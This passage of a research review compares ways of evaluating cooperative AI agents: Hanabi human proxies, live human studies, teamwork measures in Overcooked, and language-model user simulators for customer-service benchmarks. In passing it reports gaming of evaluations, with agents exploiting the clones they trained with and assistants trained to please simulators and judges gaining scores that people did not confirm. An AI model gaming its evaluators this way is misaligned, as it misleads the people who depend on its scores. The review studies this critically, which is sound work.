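Each DeepSeek-R1 result comes from 100 games, a tenth as many as the others. In the two-player version, the mean has a standard error of about 1 point, so the 4.5-point benefit of describing the conventions is probably real. In the three-player version, DeepSeek-R1 came first with 14.62 points to the improved clone's 14.03, but this lead is smaller than its standard error.

The prompt may also have hurt the model's performance. As printed in the paper, it first lists 3 clue tokens and 8 lives, but Hanabi has 8 clue tokens and 3 lives. Later lines give the correct limits, but a model that relied on the first figures would play uncertain cards too freely.

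Newer studies cover more models but use different partners. Ramesh, Jayakumar and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning*, tested 17 language models, mostly in teams made up of copies of one model. DeepSeek-R1 averaged 14.2 points in two-player games, well above both of its scores with the proxies. But the study let teams keep their points after losing their last life and played only ten games per setting, so the gap doesn't show that proxies are harder partners than copies. Teams of different models usually scored between what the weaker and the stronger model scored with their own copies. Agents trained by self-play often score far below that range when paired with each other.

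Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, also found problems with later models, including GPT-5.2. In a small version of Hanabi, most failures came from players assuming different conventions. Often the player receiving a hint assumed the Good Touch Principle, an H-Group convention under which players hint only at cards that the team will eventually play, but the player giving the hint did not follow it. So a model can use a human convention to interpret hints and still fail because it doesn't follow that convention when giving them.

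A simpler game shows the same problem more clearly. One player sees a cat or a dog and can either signal which it is with a light, without losing points, or give up 5 points to reveal the animal to the partner. A correct guess earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 10. With a stranger, the best policy is to reveal the animal. In one game between Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2, Gemini used "light on" for the cat, GPT-5.2 read it as the dog, and each model's written reasoning treated its own choice as obvious. More capable models are not reliably better at this. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol reveals the animal far less often than GPT-5.2 does.

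Neither study used the challenge's proxies, so the results can't update DeepSeek-R1's place in the table.

### An experiment with 56 players

Hu, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning*, ran the live experiment that comes closest to testing whether human proxies rank agents as people do. They trained a clone on about 240,000 two-player games from Board Game Arena, a general board-game website, and then built two agents.

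The first is an ordinary best response to the clone. The second, piKL3, first uses search to turn the clone into simulated partners of different strengths that still play much as people do. It then trains a best response to those partners, favouring moves to which the clone assigns a high probability. During a real game, it also simulates the consequences of its possible moves to avoid serious mistakes.

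The researchers recruited 56 testers through Reddit, Twitter, Facebook advertisements, the Board Game Arena forum and two Discord channels for Hanabi enthusiasts. Each tester played one game with each agent and one with a human expert, in random order. Every expert had played Hanabi for more than 500 hours. To make it harder to tell who was human, everyone had a random username, nobody could chat, and the agents paused before moving.

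The table gives average scores with standard errors. Testers rated their own skill.

| Testers | With a human expert | With the best response to a clone | With piKL3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomers (2) | 0.00 ± 0.00 | 0.00 ± 0.00 | 10.00 ± 7.07 |
| Beginners (17) | 9.12 ± 2.65 | 14.82 ± 2.42 | 14.47 ± 2.63 |
| Intermediate players (23) | 14.57 ± 2.27 | 19.48 ± 1.64 | 18.52 ± 1.79 |
| Experts (14) | 23.14 ± 0.60 | 16.93 ± 2.41 | 19.29 ± 2.14 |
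| All (56) | 14.54 ± 1.47 | 16.73 ± 1.27 | 17.18 ± 1.28 |

The standard errors are large because some games end at zero. For example, the 14 expert testers' scores with the best response to a clone are consistent with three games that scored zero and 11 that averaged 21.5. Across all 56 testers, scores with each agent had a standard deviation of about 9.5 points. With that much variation, a study that pairs each agent with different people needs about 1,400 games per agent to detect a one-point difference reliably.

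The two agents are therefore tied. Hu and colleagues write that both outperformed the human experts, but the larger lead, piKL3's 2.6 points, is only about 1.4 standard errors if the scores are treated as independent. The researchers could have tested this more precisely by comparing each tester's three scores with one another.

Expert testers did best with other experts, while beginners and intermediate players did worst with experts. Hu and colleagues suggest that experts follow a few well-known sets of conventions, which makes them predictable to one another. A beginner doesn't know those conventions and can easily misread an expert's hints.

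The overall ranking therefore depends on how many experts are in the study. The 42 testers below expert level averaged 11.7 points with a human expert, 16.7 with the best response and 16.5 with piKL3. Combining these averages with the experts' averages gives the expected result for other mixes of players.

| Share of experts among the testers | Human expert | Best response to a clone | piKL3 |
|---|---|---|---|
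| 0% | 11.7 | 16.7 | 16.5 |
| 25% (the actual study) | 14.5 | 16.7 | 17.2 |
| 50% | 17.4 | 16.8 | 17.9 |
| 75% | 20.3 | 16.9 | 18.6 |
| 100% | 23.1 | 16.9 | 19.3 |

Human experts are the worst partners in the first two rows and the best in the last two. They rank above piKL3 once experts make up about 56% of the testers. The exact figure is uncertain, but the reversal is large enough to take seriously.

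In a second experiment, experts alternated between the two agents for up to 20 games. They averaged 21.21 ± 0.59 with the best response to a clone and 22.23 ± 0.52 with piKL3. The p-value was 0.097, so it remains uncertain which agent scores higher, even with experts. Both averages were higher than in the single games. The experts may have learned how the agents play, but the two experiments also recruited their players separately.

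### The same agents with simulated partners

The ordinary best response averaged 23.19 points with the clone it had trained with and 16.73 with the 56 testers, so the simulated score was about 6.5 points too high.

Some of this gap probably comes from the agent exploiting its clone, as Hu and colleagues suspected, but some comes from the clone playing better than the people it imitates. The recorded pairs on Board Game Arena averaged 15.88 points, while the clone averaged 19.72 when paired with copies of itself. The clone always took its most probable move, so it avoided many of the occasional mistakes that people make.

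The version of piKL3 without search during games also averaged about 23 points with its simulated partners, and both agents averaged about 17 with the testers. This is a weak test of ranking, because the agents' scores were close in both settings and each agent played its simulated games with its own training partners.

The 22.59 points scored by the challenge's best response to a full-data clone may partly reflect the data that clone shares with the proxies. When Hu and colleagues tested an agent trained in much the same way, it scored over 6 points lower with a varied group of people than with its clone, but only 2 points lower with experts in the longer experiment. The 22.59 could therefore be close to what experienced hanab.live players would score with the agent, but far too high for most other people.

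The off-belief agent's score of 21.04 points is easier to interpret. The agent used no human games, so its score can't come from training with a model similar to the proxies.

A cleaner test would divide the players into two groups, build the proxies from one group's games and train the best-response agent with a clone of the other group. If the agent still scored about 22.6 with the proxies, it would have learned something that hanab.live players have in common. The organisers could run this test only if their private data identify the players, which the released games don't.

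### Other-Play and off-belief learning with people

In the study that introduced Other-Play, agents trained with it scored higher with people than agents trained by self-play. Other-Play also scored higher with the challenge's proxies, by 13.91 points to 10.16. This agreement is encouraging but weak evidence, since two unrelated rankings would agree on a single pair half the time. The live test also let teams keep their points after losing the last life, which probably favoured an agent with Other-Play's pattern of results.

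*In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2025) reports a live study of 241 people, mainly about which teammates people prefer. The study included Other-Play and off-belief learning. Before recruiting anyone, the researchers had each agent play 125 games with every other agent in a varied pool.

| Partners | Other-Play | Off-belief learning, level 4 |
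|---|---|---|
| Varied pool of AI agents | 16.40 | 13.54 |
| Human proxies from hanab.live | 13.91 | 21.04 |

The two evaluations rank the agents in opposite orders, so they can't both match the order that people would give. The comparison isn't exact, because Siu and colleagues used a version of Other-Play that had also learned to predict which of its own cards were playable, while the challenge's organisers trained their own version. Still, it's hard to explain a difference of 7 points in one direction and 3 in the other by training details alone.

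Off-belief learning also scores much lower with a clone of different players. The 2022 paper reports that methods without human data, including off-belief learning, scored about 16 points with a clone of Board Game Arena players. Hu and colleagues had obtained game data from the same site for the original work on off-belief learning. A plain clone loses more games through its own mistakes than the challenge's proxies do, which could explain part of the 5-point difference. The rest may arise because the hanab.live community plays in a way that suits off-belief agents.

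Fukushima and Puphal (2026), in *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions in Humans and AI*, give a reason to expect this. They compared hanab.live players with five levels of off-belief agents, measuring how much less often cards failed than expected from the hints' literal meaning. In most common situations, people and agents at level 2 and above had similar results.

The main exception was the indirect hint, which points to one card but is meant to get the partner to play another. About 4% of people's plays in a general sample of hanab.live games followed such a hint, compared with 0.5% of the level-5 agent's plays. An off-belief agent will probably misread some of these hints, but they are rare enough that it can still score well with partners who use them.

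### Which people do the proxies represent?

The proxies learned only from hanab.live games. Fukushima and Puphal say their own sample from the site describes "taught play, not typical human play", and the games in the challenge are even less typical.

| Two-player games | Average score |
|---|---|
| Proxies' dataset, from hanab.live | 23.09 |
| General sample of completed hanab.live games | 18.5 |
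| Board Game Arena games, unfiltered | 15.88 |

The first two rows come from the same website, so the difference of more than 4 points must come largely from how the researchers selected the games. Fukushima and Puphal describe the challenge's released games as selected by score, and none scores below 13. The general sample's standard deviation of 9.6 points would fit players who lose about one game in five and average a little over 23 in the rest.

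The proxies therefore imitate hanab.live players in games that went well, so they probably cope with unfamiliar agents better than people do. Where people would misread an agent's hints and lose the game, a proxy that learned only from successful games may recover. Reinforcement learning adds to the problem, because it rewards the proxy for avoiding those losses.

In the 2022 experiment, the expert testers are the closest match to the proxies. They averaged 23.14 points with human experts, and the proxies average 22.76 with each other. A ranking made with the proxies is most likely to hold for experienced players who know the conventions. It could be badly wrong for beginners. An expert who follows the H-Group conventions would presumably score very well with the proxies, yet most of the 2022 testers did worse with an expert than with either AI agent.

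For an agent meant for hanab.live, the challenge is a sensible first test. An agent meant for the general public also needs other proxies, such as ones trained on unfiltered Board Game Arena games. Reporting each community's scores separately would be better than averaging them, because the right weights depend on who will use the agent.

The proxies still need to be tested in direct play with people, a check that Dizdarević and colleagues themselves identify as missing. Having people play with the agents on the leaderboard would also test the ranking, and a rough version is feasible. With a standard deviation of 9.5 points, it takes about 30 games per agent to detect the 7-point gap between off-belief learning and Fictitious Co-Play. Detecting the 1.6-point gap between off-belief learning and the best response to a clone would take more than 500. Sixty players from hanab.live and sixty from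 Board Game Arena, each playing once with every agent, could therefore show whether the large gaps hold in each community, but not which of the top two agents is better.

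## What does the team score leave out?

A team score doesn't show whether a person understood the agent, trusted it or would choose to play with it again. A behaviour-cloned partner can't provide this information, because it has no opinion of the agent. Researchers have to ask live players, whose answers sometimes contradict the scores.

### Similar scores and a clear preference

The sharpest contradiction comes from *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2021), in which 29 adults played with two agents. SmartBot follows hand-written rules, while Other-Play learned by a method meant to prepare it for unfamiliar partners. When paired with copies of themselves, SmartBot averages 23.0 points and Other-Play 24.1. The researchers expected people to score higher with Other-Play and to prefer it.

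After a practice game, each person played three games with one agent and three with the other. The researchers balanced the order and didn't say which agent was which. After every game, players rated 12 statements, such as "I understand the agent's intentions", on a seven-point scale. At the end, they answered eight questions comparing the two agents.

The choice of agent made no significant difference to the score (p = 0.709), but this rules out only a large difference. If scores varied as much as in the 2022 Hanabi experiment, where the standard deviation was 9.5 points per game, a study of this size would usually detect a 4-point gap but miss a 2-point one.

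The preferences were much clearer. On seven of the eight direct questions, players significantly favoured SmartBot. They preferred playing with it, trusted it more, and thought it more reliable and the better Hanabi player. Opinions split only on which agent was more mentally demanding. Some players found Other-Play undemanding because they had given up on it, and one of them complained, "I gave him information and he just throws it away."

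Three people reached 24 points in a game with Other-Play. Over three games, they totalled 57, 68 and 70 points with it, compared with 28, 48 and 35 with SmartBot. Yet all three expressed the strongest possible preference for SmartBot. Siu and colleagues singled them out for their high scores with Other-Play, so they aren't typical, but they show that people can strongly prefer the partner they score worse with.

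The 19 players who rated themselves most experienced gave Other-Play lower ratings for teamwork, comfort and mutual understanding than the other ten did, but the two groups rated SmartBot about the same. The tests treat each player's three ratings as independent, so their p-values are too low, but most of the differences exceed one standard deviation. Experienced players probably rated Other-Play lower because they expect hints to follow familiar patterns. Some Other-Play agents use a colour hint to mean "discard your fifth card", which a person could learn only by watching many games.

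### Where ratings follow the score, and where they don't

In Overcooked, players' ratings have matched team scores more closely. Wang and colleagues asked the players in their live study to rank the agents and found the rankings generally consistent with the team scores. Zhang and colleagues had each player rate six agents from 1 to 5. The agent with the highest team score was also rated the most adaptable, the least frustrating and the least likely to get in the way.

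Chang and colleagues found a large difference in performance between teams with two kinds of AI partner, but no matching difference in how people rated those partners. In their waiter-and-chef game, each waiter practised for 75 minutes with one of three kinds of chef: a person, an AI agent that imitated people's choices of dish, or a rule-based agent that followed the waiter's recommendations. On a scale from 0 to 1, teams with the rule-based chef earned 0.29 more in tips per game than teams with the imitator. Yet waiters' ratings of the two AI chefs for trust, reliance, adaptability and predictability did not differ significantly. Waiters rated human chefs higher than either AI chef on almost every measure, although nobody had told them which kind of chef they had.

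### Why the studies disagree

Small samples explain part of this. Chang and colleagues' statistics imply that there were 25 waiters in the three practice groups, or about eight per kind of chef. Comparing two groups of eight gives an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it is at least about 1.4 standard deviations, so the study could have missed a moderate preference among waiters. The waiters also filled in the questionnaire after six more games with human chefs, which may have made both AI chefs look poor by comparison.

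The wording of the questions also matters. The trust rating in that study combined words such as "likeable", "deceptive" and "underhanded". Serving half as many customers doesn't make a chef more deceptive, so there is little reason to expect this rating to change with the tips.

The 2021 Hanabi study shows that the form of a question can change the result even with the same players. When players rated the statement "I do not trust the agent" after each game, their ratings of the two agents did not differ significantly. When asked at the end which agent they trusted more, they chose SmartBot. The same happened with reliability. A direct comparison is more sensitive, but it requires each person to play with both agents, which the waiters did not do.

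Researchers often write or adapt their own survey questions, which makes ratings hard to compare across studies. *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* (2026) offers standard scales for how cooperative a partner seems and how much the pair feels like a team. The scales were developed with data from 409 people in three studies. In one study, 94 people each played two Hanabi games with another person, two with a rule-based agent and two with a learned agent, so the ratings of the human partner can serve as a baseline for the ratings of the agents.

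A larger Hanabi study weakens the 2021 finding that people preferred SmartBot, a rule-based agent, to Other-Play, a learned one. In 2025, Siu and colleagues tested eight agents, and people rated SmartBot and Other-Play about equally. Both studies seem to have used the same version of Other-Play, so the change probably comes from the players or from the other agents in the test. Less experienced players had already rated the two similarly in 2021. The 2025 study also included a bot that plays at random, and almost any agent seems competent by comparison. Agents trained by off-belief learning were among the best rated, so people don't simply dislike learned agents.

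The 2025 games also support the broader finding. The correlation between team score and ratings of teamwork was 0.35, and it fell to 0.20 without the random bot. The score therefore accounts for 12% of the variation in ratings, or 4% without that bot.

Differences between the games probably explain much of the remaining disagreement. Wang et al. and Zhang et al. used layouts where two cooks share narrow paths. An agent that blocks the way annoys its partner and reduces the team's soup deliveries, so ratings and scores fall together. In Hanabi, an ignored hint can irritate a player without lowering the score, while an unlucky deck can lead to a low score even when both play well. The waiter and chef take turns, so neither can get in the other's way.

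### What game records can show

Some aspects of teamwork can be measured from the record of a game. In Overcooked, a collision happens when both cooks try to enter the same square and neither moves. Counting collisions alone favours teams that do little, so it is better to divide the count by the number of soups delivered. A team with 30 collisions and ten soups has 3 collisions per delivery, while one with 12 collisions and two soups has 6. The ratio is undefined for a game without deliveries, so a researcher should add up collisions and soups over all games before dividing. The ratio is also useless in the Forced Coordination and Asymmetric Advantages layouts, where the cooks work in separate areas and can't collide.

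Idle time and each player's share of the work are just as easy to compute. They show who was busy, but not whether either player's work helped the other. Biswas, Palod and colleagues (2026), in *Who is Helping Whom?*, measure that more directly. They describe every action by the facts it requires and the facts it makes true. Two actions by different players are interdependent if

add(giver's action) ⊆ pre(receiver's action)

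Here "add" is the set of facts the first action makes true, and "pre" is the set the second action requires. If one cook puts an onion on the counter and the other picks it up, the first action has made the second possible.

The measure counts such a pair as a constructive interdependence, which in Overcooked is in effect a useful handover, only if it passes two further tests. First, the object has to contribute to the goal, as an onion does when it ends up in a finished soup. Second, the giver must not get the object back in the same state, and the receiver must not have had it in that state before, which rules out players just passing it back and forth.

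### High scores without cooperation

Biswas and colleagues applied the measure in two layouts. In Forced Coordination, every soup depends on both cooks, but in Counter Circuit either cook can do the whole job alone. The COLE and HSP agents both averaged 120 points in Counter Circuit when paired with copies of themselves, but COLE pairs made 10.2 useful handovers per game and HSP pairs only 1.8.

The researchers also recruited 36 students, five of them for a pilot. The table gives averages per game with people.

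| Agent | Counter Circuit: score | Counter Circuit: useful handovers | Forced Coordination: score | Forced Coordination: useful handovers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COLE | 76.2 | 1.89 | 56.9 | 11.37 |
| MEP | 50.0 | 0.92 | 44.1 | 8.69 |
| HSP | 41.1 | 1.38 | 60.6 | 12.05 |
| FCP | 22.6 | 0.97 | 35.3 | 7.06 |

In Counter Circuit, teams with the COLE agent delivered almost four soups, which take about 15 onions and dishes in total. Teammates usefully passed each other fewer than two of those items. The correlation between team score and useful handovers was 0.19 in this layout and 0.81 in Forced Coordination.

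The second correlation is less impressive than it looks, because in Forced Coordination the measure is nearly the team score divided by 5. Each 20-point soup in this layout needs three onions and a dish to cross the counter, which makes four handovers, or one for every 5 points. Dividing the average scores by 5 gives 11.4, 8.8, 12.1 and 7.1, almost exactly the handovers in the table.

Counting handovers does add information in Counter Circuit, but more handovers are not always better. Two cooks who each run their own pot and step aside for each other may be cooperating well without passing anything. The count also reveals little about who adapted to whom, so Biswas and colleagues measured how often an agent failed to pick up an object the person had made available. This happened 70% to 98% of the time in Counter Circuit. Some of those objects were probably not offers, since people also put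 things down because their hands are full. Even in Forced Coordination, where the person has no other use for a passed onion, agents left 37% to 41% untouched. The gap between the layouts is therefore better evidence that agents ignored their partners than the 98% alone.

A cleaner test uses a scripted partner that always passes onions across the counter. The COLE agent ignored 89% of the partner's offers and the MEP agent 76%. The HSP and FCP agents ignored all of them and scored zero. But the HSP agent in the study by Yu and colleagues did well in this layout with a script that also put onions on the counter. The result must depend on details of the script or on the particular trained agent, so testing with one script can't establish that a training method produces uncooperative agents.

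A simpler check is to have each person play the layout alone first. If someone delivers four soups alone and four with the agent, the agent added nothing, although the team's 80 points may look respectable in a table. If the total rises from one soup to three, the agent added two, despite the lower team score. This check works only on layouts where one cook can finish the job, but those are also where a useless partner is most likely to go unnoticed in the team score.

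Designers can also reward useful handovers during training. When Biswas and colleagues did this with FCP, MEP and HSP agents, handovers rose and the task score stayed about the same. But a high handover count is then weaker evidence of cooperation, because an agent may have learned to pass onions whether or not its partner benefits.

### What clones can measure and what needs people

Any measure based on the game record can be computed with a clone, but the clone's own habits affect the result.

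| Measure | With a clone | With people |
|---|---|---|
| Collisions per delivery | Possible, but the rule for stuck clones cuts collisions short | Includes people learning to keep clear |
| Useful handovers | Possible, but the count may be far off | Shows how often real teams pass things |
| Offers taken up | Possible; a script makes offers more reliably | Shows responses to the offers people make |
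| Gain over playing alone | Possible, if the clone can finish the task | Shows how much the agent helps a given person |
| Trust, frustration and preference | Not possible | Needs a questionnaire or a choice |

The study by Biswas and colleagues gives a rough idea of the errors that come from testing with clones instead of people. In Counter Circuit, the COLE agent made 7.5 useful handovers per game with a clone and 1.9 with people. The clone games produced more soup, but they still had three times as many useful handovers per soup. Ranking the four agents by useful handovers gave nearly the same order with the clone as with people (rank correlation 0.80), though a random order would match at least as well one time in six.

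Tests without people might still help predict what people will like. In the 2025 study, Siu and colleagues found that some measures computed from AI play alone predicted preferences better than the human–AI team score did. These included how varied an agent's actions are and how well it plays with other AI agents. With only eight agents and several measures, some strong correlations will appear by chance, so these predictors need testing on new agents.

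A clone also can't show when a person would give up on an agent. Some of the Hanabi players stopped trying to work with Other-Play, whereas a clone would have kept giving hints as before. In a study of three games, giving up lowers the score by a few points, but outside a study the person can stop using the agent. Researchers could test which agent players would keep using by letting them choose their partner for a final game with a bonus for a high score. A player who picks the agent they scored less with is giving up money to do so, which is stronger evidence of preference than a rating.

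## Can language models stand in for human users?

A customer-service chatbot is also a cooperative agent, because it can help only if the customer explains the problem and answers its questions. Developers now often test such assistants with a user simulator, a second language model that plays the customer. Assistants usually succeed more often with simulated users than with people. Few studies have checked whether tests with simulated users rank assistants in the same order as tests with people. Most of those that did found the same broad order, but not always the same best assistant.

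### How a simulated user works

τ-bench, a widely used benchmark for customer-service assistants, has 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks. Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, describe how each one runs:

1. The simulator receives a written brief with the customer's identity, goal and limits, such as returning one item from an order but keeping the rest. The assistant can't see this brief. It has the company's rules and a set of tools for reading and changing the database.
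2. The two models exchange messages until the conversation ends.
3. A program compares the final database with the single correct result and searches the assistant's messages for any information the customer needed. The assistant succeeds only if both checks pass.

Unlike an Overcooked clone, a user simulator is usually a general-purpose language model with a prompt, so it needs no human data from the task. It can write any message, and it can use the whole conversation when replying to the assistant. A developer can create a new simulated customer by writing a new prompt.

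But nothing in this set-up ensures that the simulator behaves as people do in the task. Developers have also trained most of these models to act as assistants, not users. Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025) found in *Flipping the Dialogue* that better assistants made worse user simulators.

### The gap in absolute success

*ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025) asked people to answer multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning with the help of GPT-4o or the weaker Llama-3.1-8b. The main study had 650 participants, and the full dataset contains 7,336 conversations about 396 questions. A language model prompted to simulate the users greatly overestimated how often people would reach the right answer, because it didn't reproduce their mistakes. Its accuracy on a question differed from people's by an average of 19 percentage points when the assistant was GPT-4o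 and 23 when it was Llama.

Many of those mistakes began with how people asked the question. When a person working with GPT-4o got a question wrong that GPT-4o always answered correctly by itself, GPT-4o had given the correct answer in only 36% of the conversations. Often the person had asked a related but ambiguous question, for example by leaving out a number the problem needed.

In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026), Zhou, Sun and colleagues had 451 people play the customer in 165 τ-bench tasks, with three people per task. The assistant, which ran on GPT-5.2, succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with people. Its success rate was higher with most of the general-purpose simulators, up to 77.8%.

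Seshadri and colleagues found a smaller overall gap, but large errors in both directions. They tested GPT-4o on 18 retail tasks, three at each of six success rates with simulated users, from 0% to 100%. The simulated average was 50% by design, while participants in the United States succeeded 45.2% of the time. People succeeded 30.8% of the time on the tasks that always failed with simulated users, but only 39.0% of the time on those with a simulated success rate of 60%. Simulated and human success rates differed by an average of 15.1 points per level.

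Some of that difference is probably due to chance. The levels come from five simulated runs per task, and a task with a true success rate of 20% fails all five runs about one time in three. Simulated users would probably also have succeeded on some of the "0%" tasks in a second set of runs.

The gap also depends on who the people are. The assistant succeeded on 50.6% of tasks for speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% for speakers of African American Vernacular English (AAVE). The simulated average of 50% is close to the first figure but more than 10 points too high for AAVE speakers. Among people aged 55 and over, the two groups differed by 19 points, although only 22 AAVE speakers were in that age range. Success rates for younger participants in India, Kenya and Nigeria didn't differ significantly from those of Americans of the same age.

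The choice of simulator also affects measured success. When Seshadri and colleagues kept GPT-4o as the assistant but changed the model that played the customer, success on the full set of retail tasks ranged from 67.0% to 75.9%. A difference of several percentage points between two published success rates may therefore come from the simulated customers.

### Problems with the human baseline

The people in these studies were also playing customers, following a brief. Seshadri and colleagues examined 45 failed conversations with human users and 45 with simulated users. They attributed the failure to the user in 62% of the human conversations and 40% of the simulated ones. Some of the people may have misread or forgotten their instructions. A real customer is less likely to forget which shoes they want to return, so role-play could make the human success rate lower than it would be with real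 customers.

The automatic check is another source of error. Zhou, Sun and colleagues asked their participants whether the assistant had completed the task. They said yes for 71% of the conversations that failed the check and 67% of those that passed, so the check's result was almost unrelated to the users' opinion. Users can't see the database and may not notice a wrong refund, but later audits have also found faults in the benchmark's tasks and checks. A simulator could match the human success rate on this check exactly and still reveal little about whether customers would be satisfied.

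### Do simulated and live users rank assistants alike?

Neither τ-bench study can show whether simulated users rank assistants correctly, because each compared simulated users with people on only one assistant. Chang, Anderson and Hofman tested two assistants and reported how well their simulator predicted results on individual questions, but not whether it ranked the assistants correctly. In their study, GPT-4o's lead over Llama shrank from 25 percentage points when each model answered alone to 9 when people used them, or 5 if people had first tried the question themselves.

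Five other studies allow some comparison of rankings:

- Dou, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *SimulatorArena*, collected 909 conversations in which people got help with a maths problem or a document, then rated the assistant.
- *EIBench* (2026) tests how well models handle other people's emotions. Annotators chatted with two unnamed models and chose the better one.
- Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM-X*, asked people from 52 countries to rank four models after talking to all of them, and created a simulated twin of each person from their profile.
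- Kim, Wu and Kim (2026), in *SWE-WhatIf*, built simulated users from recorded coding sessions and compared their ranking of coding models with one from Agent Arena, which is based on live users.
- Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, trained two assistants with different simulators and had people compare both with the untrained original.

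The table includes Spearman's rank correlation, which was used for Overcooked above, and Kendall's. Kendall's is the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders.

| Study | Live users | Assistants | Agreement with live users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dou and colleagues | 107 | 9 | Spearman 0.77 for tutoring, 0.70 for documents |
| *EIBench* | – | – | Spearman 0.82 and 0.70 with two simulators |
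| Kirk and colleagues | 530 | 4 | Same order |
| Kim and colleagues | Agent Arena users, on other tasks | 5 | Kendall 0.80 |
| Suh and colleagues | 283 | 3 | A 20-point lead with one simulator disappeared |

The correlations from Dou and colleagues look strong, but each is calculated over 27 groups rather than nine assistants, because every assistant's conversations are split by the difficulty of the problem or the type of document. If hard problems lower the ratings of all assistants, simulated and live ratings will correlate even if a different assistant scores best in each. For documents, people also rated all the assistants about equally except two weak ones. This is like the Overcooked comparisons where every kind of partner put the self-play agent last.

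Their best simulators also relied on data that a developer testing a new product may not have. Each received a profile of a particular user, including habits such as message length, which the researchers had extracted from that user's real conversation. Without profiles, the correlations were 0.61 and 0.55. But a tutoring conversation with a profile-based simulator cost only $0.09, compared with $5.33 for one with a person.

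Kirk and colleagues' simulated users got the overall order right but predicted individuals poorly. The average Kendall correlation between a person's ranking and their simulated twin's was 0.11, meaning the two agreed on about 56% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. People's own ratings and rankings of the same conversations had a correlation of 0.57, or agreement on about 79% of pairs.

The overall ranking could still be right because many individual errors cancelled out. For example, the simulated users ranked the first model in their list best 45% of the time and the last model best 7% of the time. The researchers had randomised the list order, so this bias helped each model about equally. With four models, a random ranking would also match people's ranking one time in 24. In an easier version, where the simulated users read the real conversations instead of holding their own, they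 reversed the top two models, which people had ranked close together.

In *EIBench*, the simulators and people disagreed about which models were best, which is what a developer most needs to know. Both simulators placed the two models that people ranked first and second in the middle. Each simulator also gave a higher score to its own underlying model, so the correlations exclude those scores.

Kim and colleagues' result is encouraging because their simulated users and the Agent Arena users worked on different tasks. With five models and no ties, a Kendall correlation of 0.80 means the two rankings differ in the order of only one pair. A random ranking would do at least as well about 4% of the time.

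### Training an assistant to please the simulator

The experiment by Suh and colleagues resembles the case of an Overcooked agent that exploits its clone. They trained one assistant with a model prompted to play the user and another with a simulator fine-tuned (trained further) on real conversations. Language-model judges scored the simulated conversations from 0 to 100. In the live study, people wrote a blog post, a story or a personal statement with two of the assistants side by side.

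| Assistant | Score with the prompted simulator | Score with the fine-tuned simulator | Share of live comparisons won against the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 68.5 | 60.9 | – |
| Trained with the prompted simulator | 88.5 | 72.9 | 50.6% |
| Trained with the fine-tuned simulator | 88.7 | 82.5 | 58.1% |

With the prompted simulator, training seemed to improve the assistant a lot, but people noticed no difference between it and the original. The fine-tuned simulator correctly put the best assistant clearly ahead, but it also gave the other trained assistant a 12-point lead over the original that people did not confirm. The simulators may not be the only cause of these mismatches, because the same judges had supplied the training rewards, and both assistants may have learned to write in a way that the judges liked more than people did.

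A more realistic user simulator doesn't necessarily rank agents more accurately. Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, compared six simulators using 351 recorded sessions with real users. The simulator that best reproduced a reference ranking of agents was not the one that behaved most like the users. The researchers also told a simulator to favour one agent. This changed the agents' ranks, but none of three existing methods for checking simulators detected the bias.

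### Too polite, too articulate and too alike

Several studies measured how simulated users differ from people. The simulated figures here all come from GPT-4o.

| Measure | People | Simulated users | Study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short messages to customer service | 29.0% | 1.0% | Zhou, Sun and colleagues |
| Polite messages to customer service | 15.3% | 49.0% | Zhou, Sun and colleagues |
| Average words per message to a maths tutor | 15.5 | 87.6 | Dou and colleagues |
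| Flattery of the assistant, from 1 to 10 | 1.2 | 3.4 | Kirk and colleagues |
| Naturalness of the writing, from 1 to 10 | 7.3 | 2.3 | Kirk and colleagues |

Simulated users also tend to give too much information too early. A real customer might write only that they need help with a return, while a simulated one supplies a name, an email address and an order number in the first message, so the assistant never has to ask for them. Kim and colleagues found the same problem in coding. In 78% of its sessions, a simulator that had only a list of the user's goals asked for something earlier than the real user had.

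People also differ more from one another than simulated users do. Kirk and colleagues asked both groups for a conversation on any subject, or on a controversial one. Simulated users favoured general policy debates, such as remote work and universal basic income. Only people brought up some of the more sensitive subjects, such as abortion, and recent events that were missing from GPT-4o's training data.

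These differences could plausibly explain the inflated success rates, but the studies don't establish how much each contributes. Zhou, Sun and colleagues wrote a new prompt based on their findings and tried it with GPT-5-mini on 50 tasks. Some of the model's behaviour became more human, but the average error in its success rates rose from 18 to 29 percentage points. By contrast, Seshadri and colleagues reduced the error for some of the groups their simulator had represented worst by telling it to be less polite. People also adapt to an assistant during a conversation, which a prompt about writing style doesn't address.

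### Does training on real conversations help?

Naous and colleagues trained their user simulator, UserLM, by behaviour cloning, with messages in place of game moves. The training data were about 344,000 conversations between people and ChatGPT, each with a short summary by GPT-4o of what the user wanted. UserLM learned to use the summary and the conversation so far to predict the user's next message and when the user would stop.

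GPT-4o solved 74.6% of a set of coding and maths tasks with a prompted simulator and 57.4% with UserLM. No live users attempted the same tasks, so the lower figure may not be closer to how GPT-4o would perform with people. In the τ-bench study, UserLM was a worse substitute for people than many prompted models. Zhou, Sun and colleagues combined their measures of behaviour, success and ratings into an index where 100 means a perfect match with people. UserLM scored 62.0 and the best prompted model scored 76.0, while comparing one group of people with another gave a score of 92.7.

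The other three specially trained simulators in that study scored at most 67.2. All four produced success rates below the human figure of 63.6%. The researchers attribute the low rates to the simulators' trouble following a complicated brief rather than to realistic behaviour. UserLM, for example, sometimes opened the conversation by introducing itself as a customer-service agent.

Training worked much better when the recordings came from the task itself. Chang, Anderson and Hofman fine-tuned their simulator on human conversations covering 60% of their questions and tested it on the remaining questions.

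| Predicting people's accuracy on new questions | With GPT-4o | With Llama-3.1-8b |
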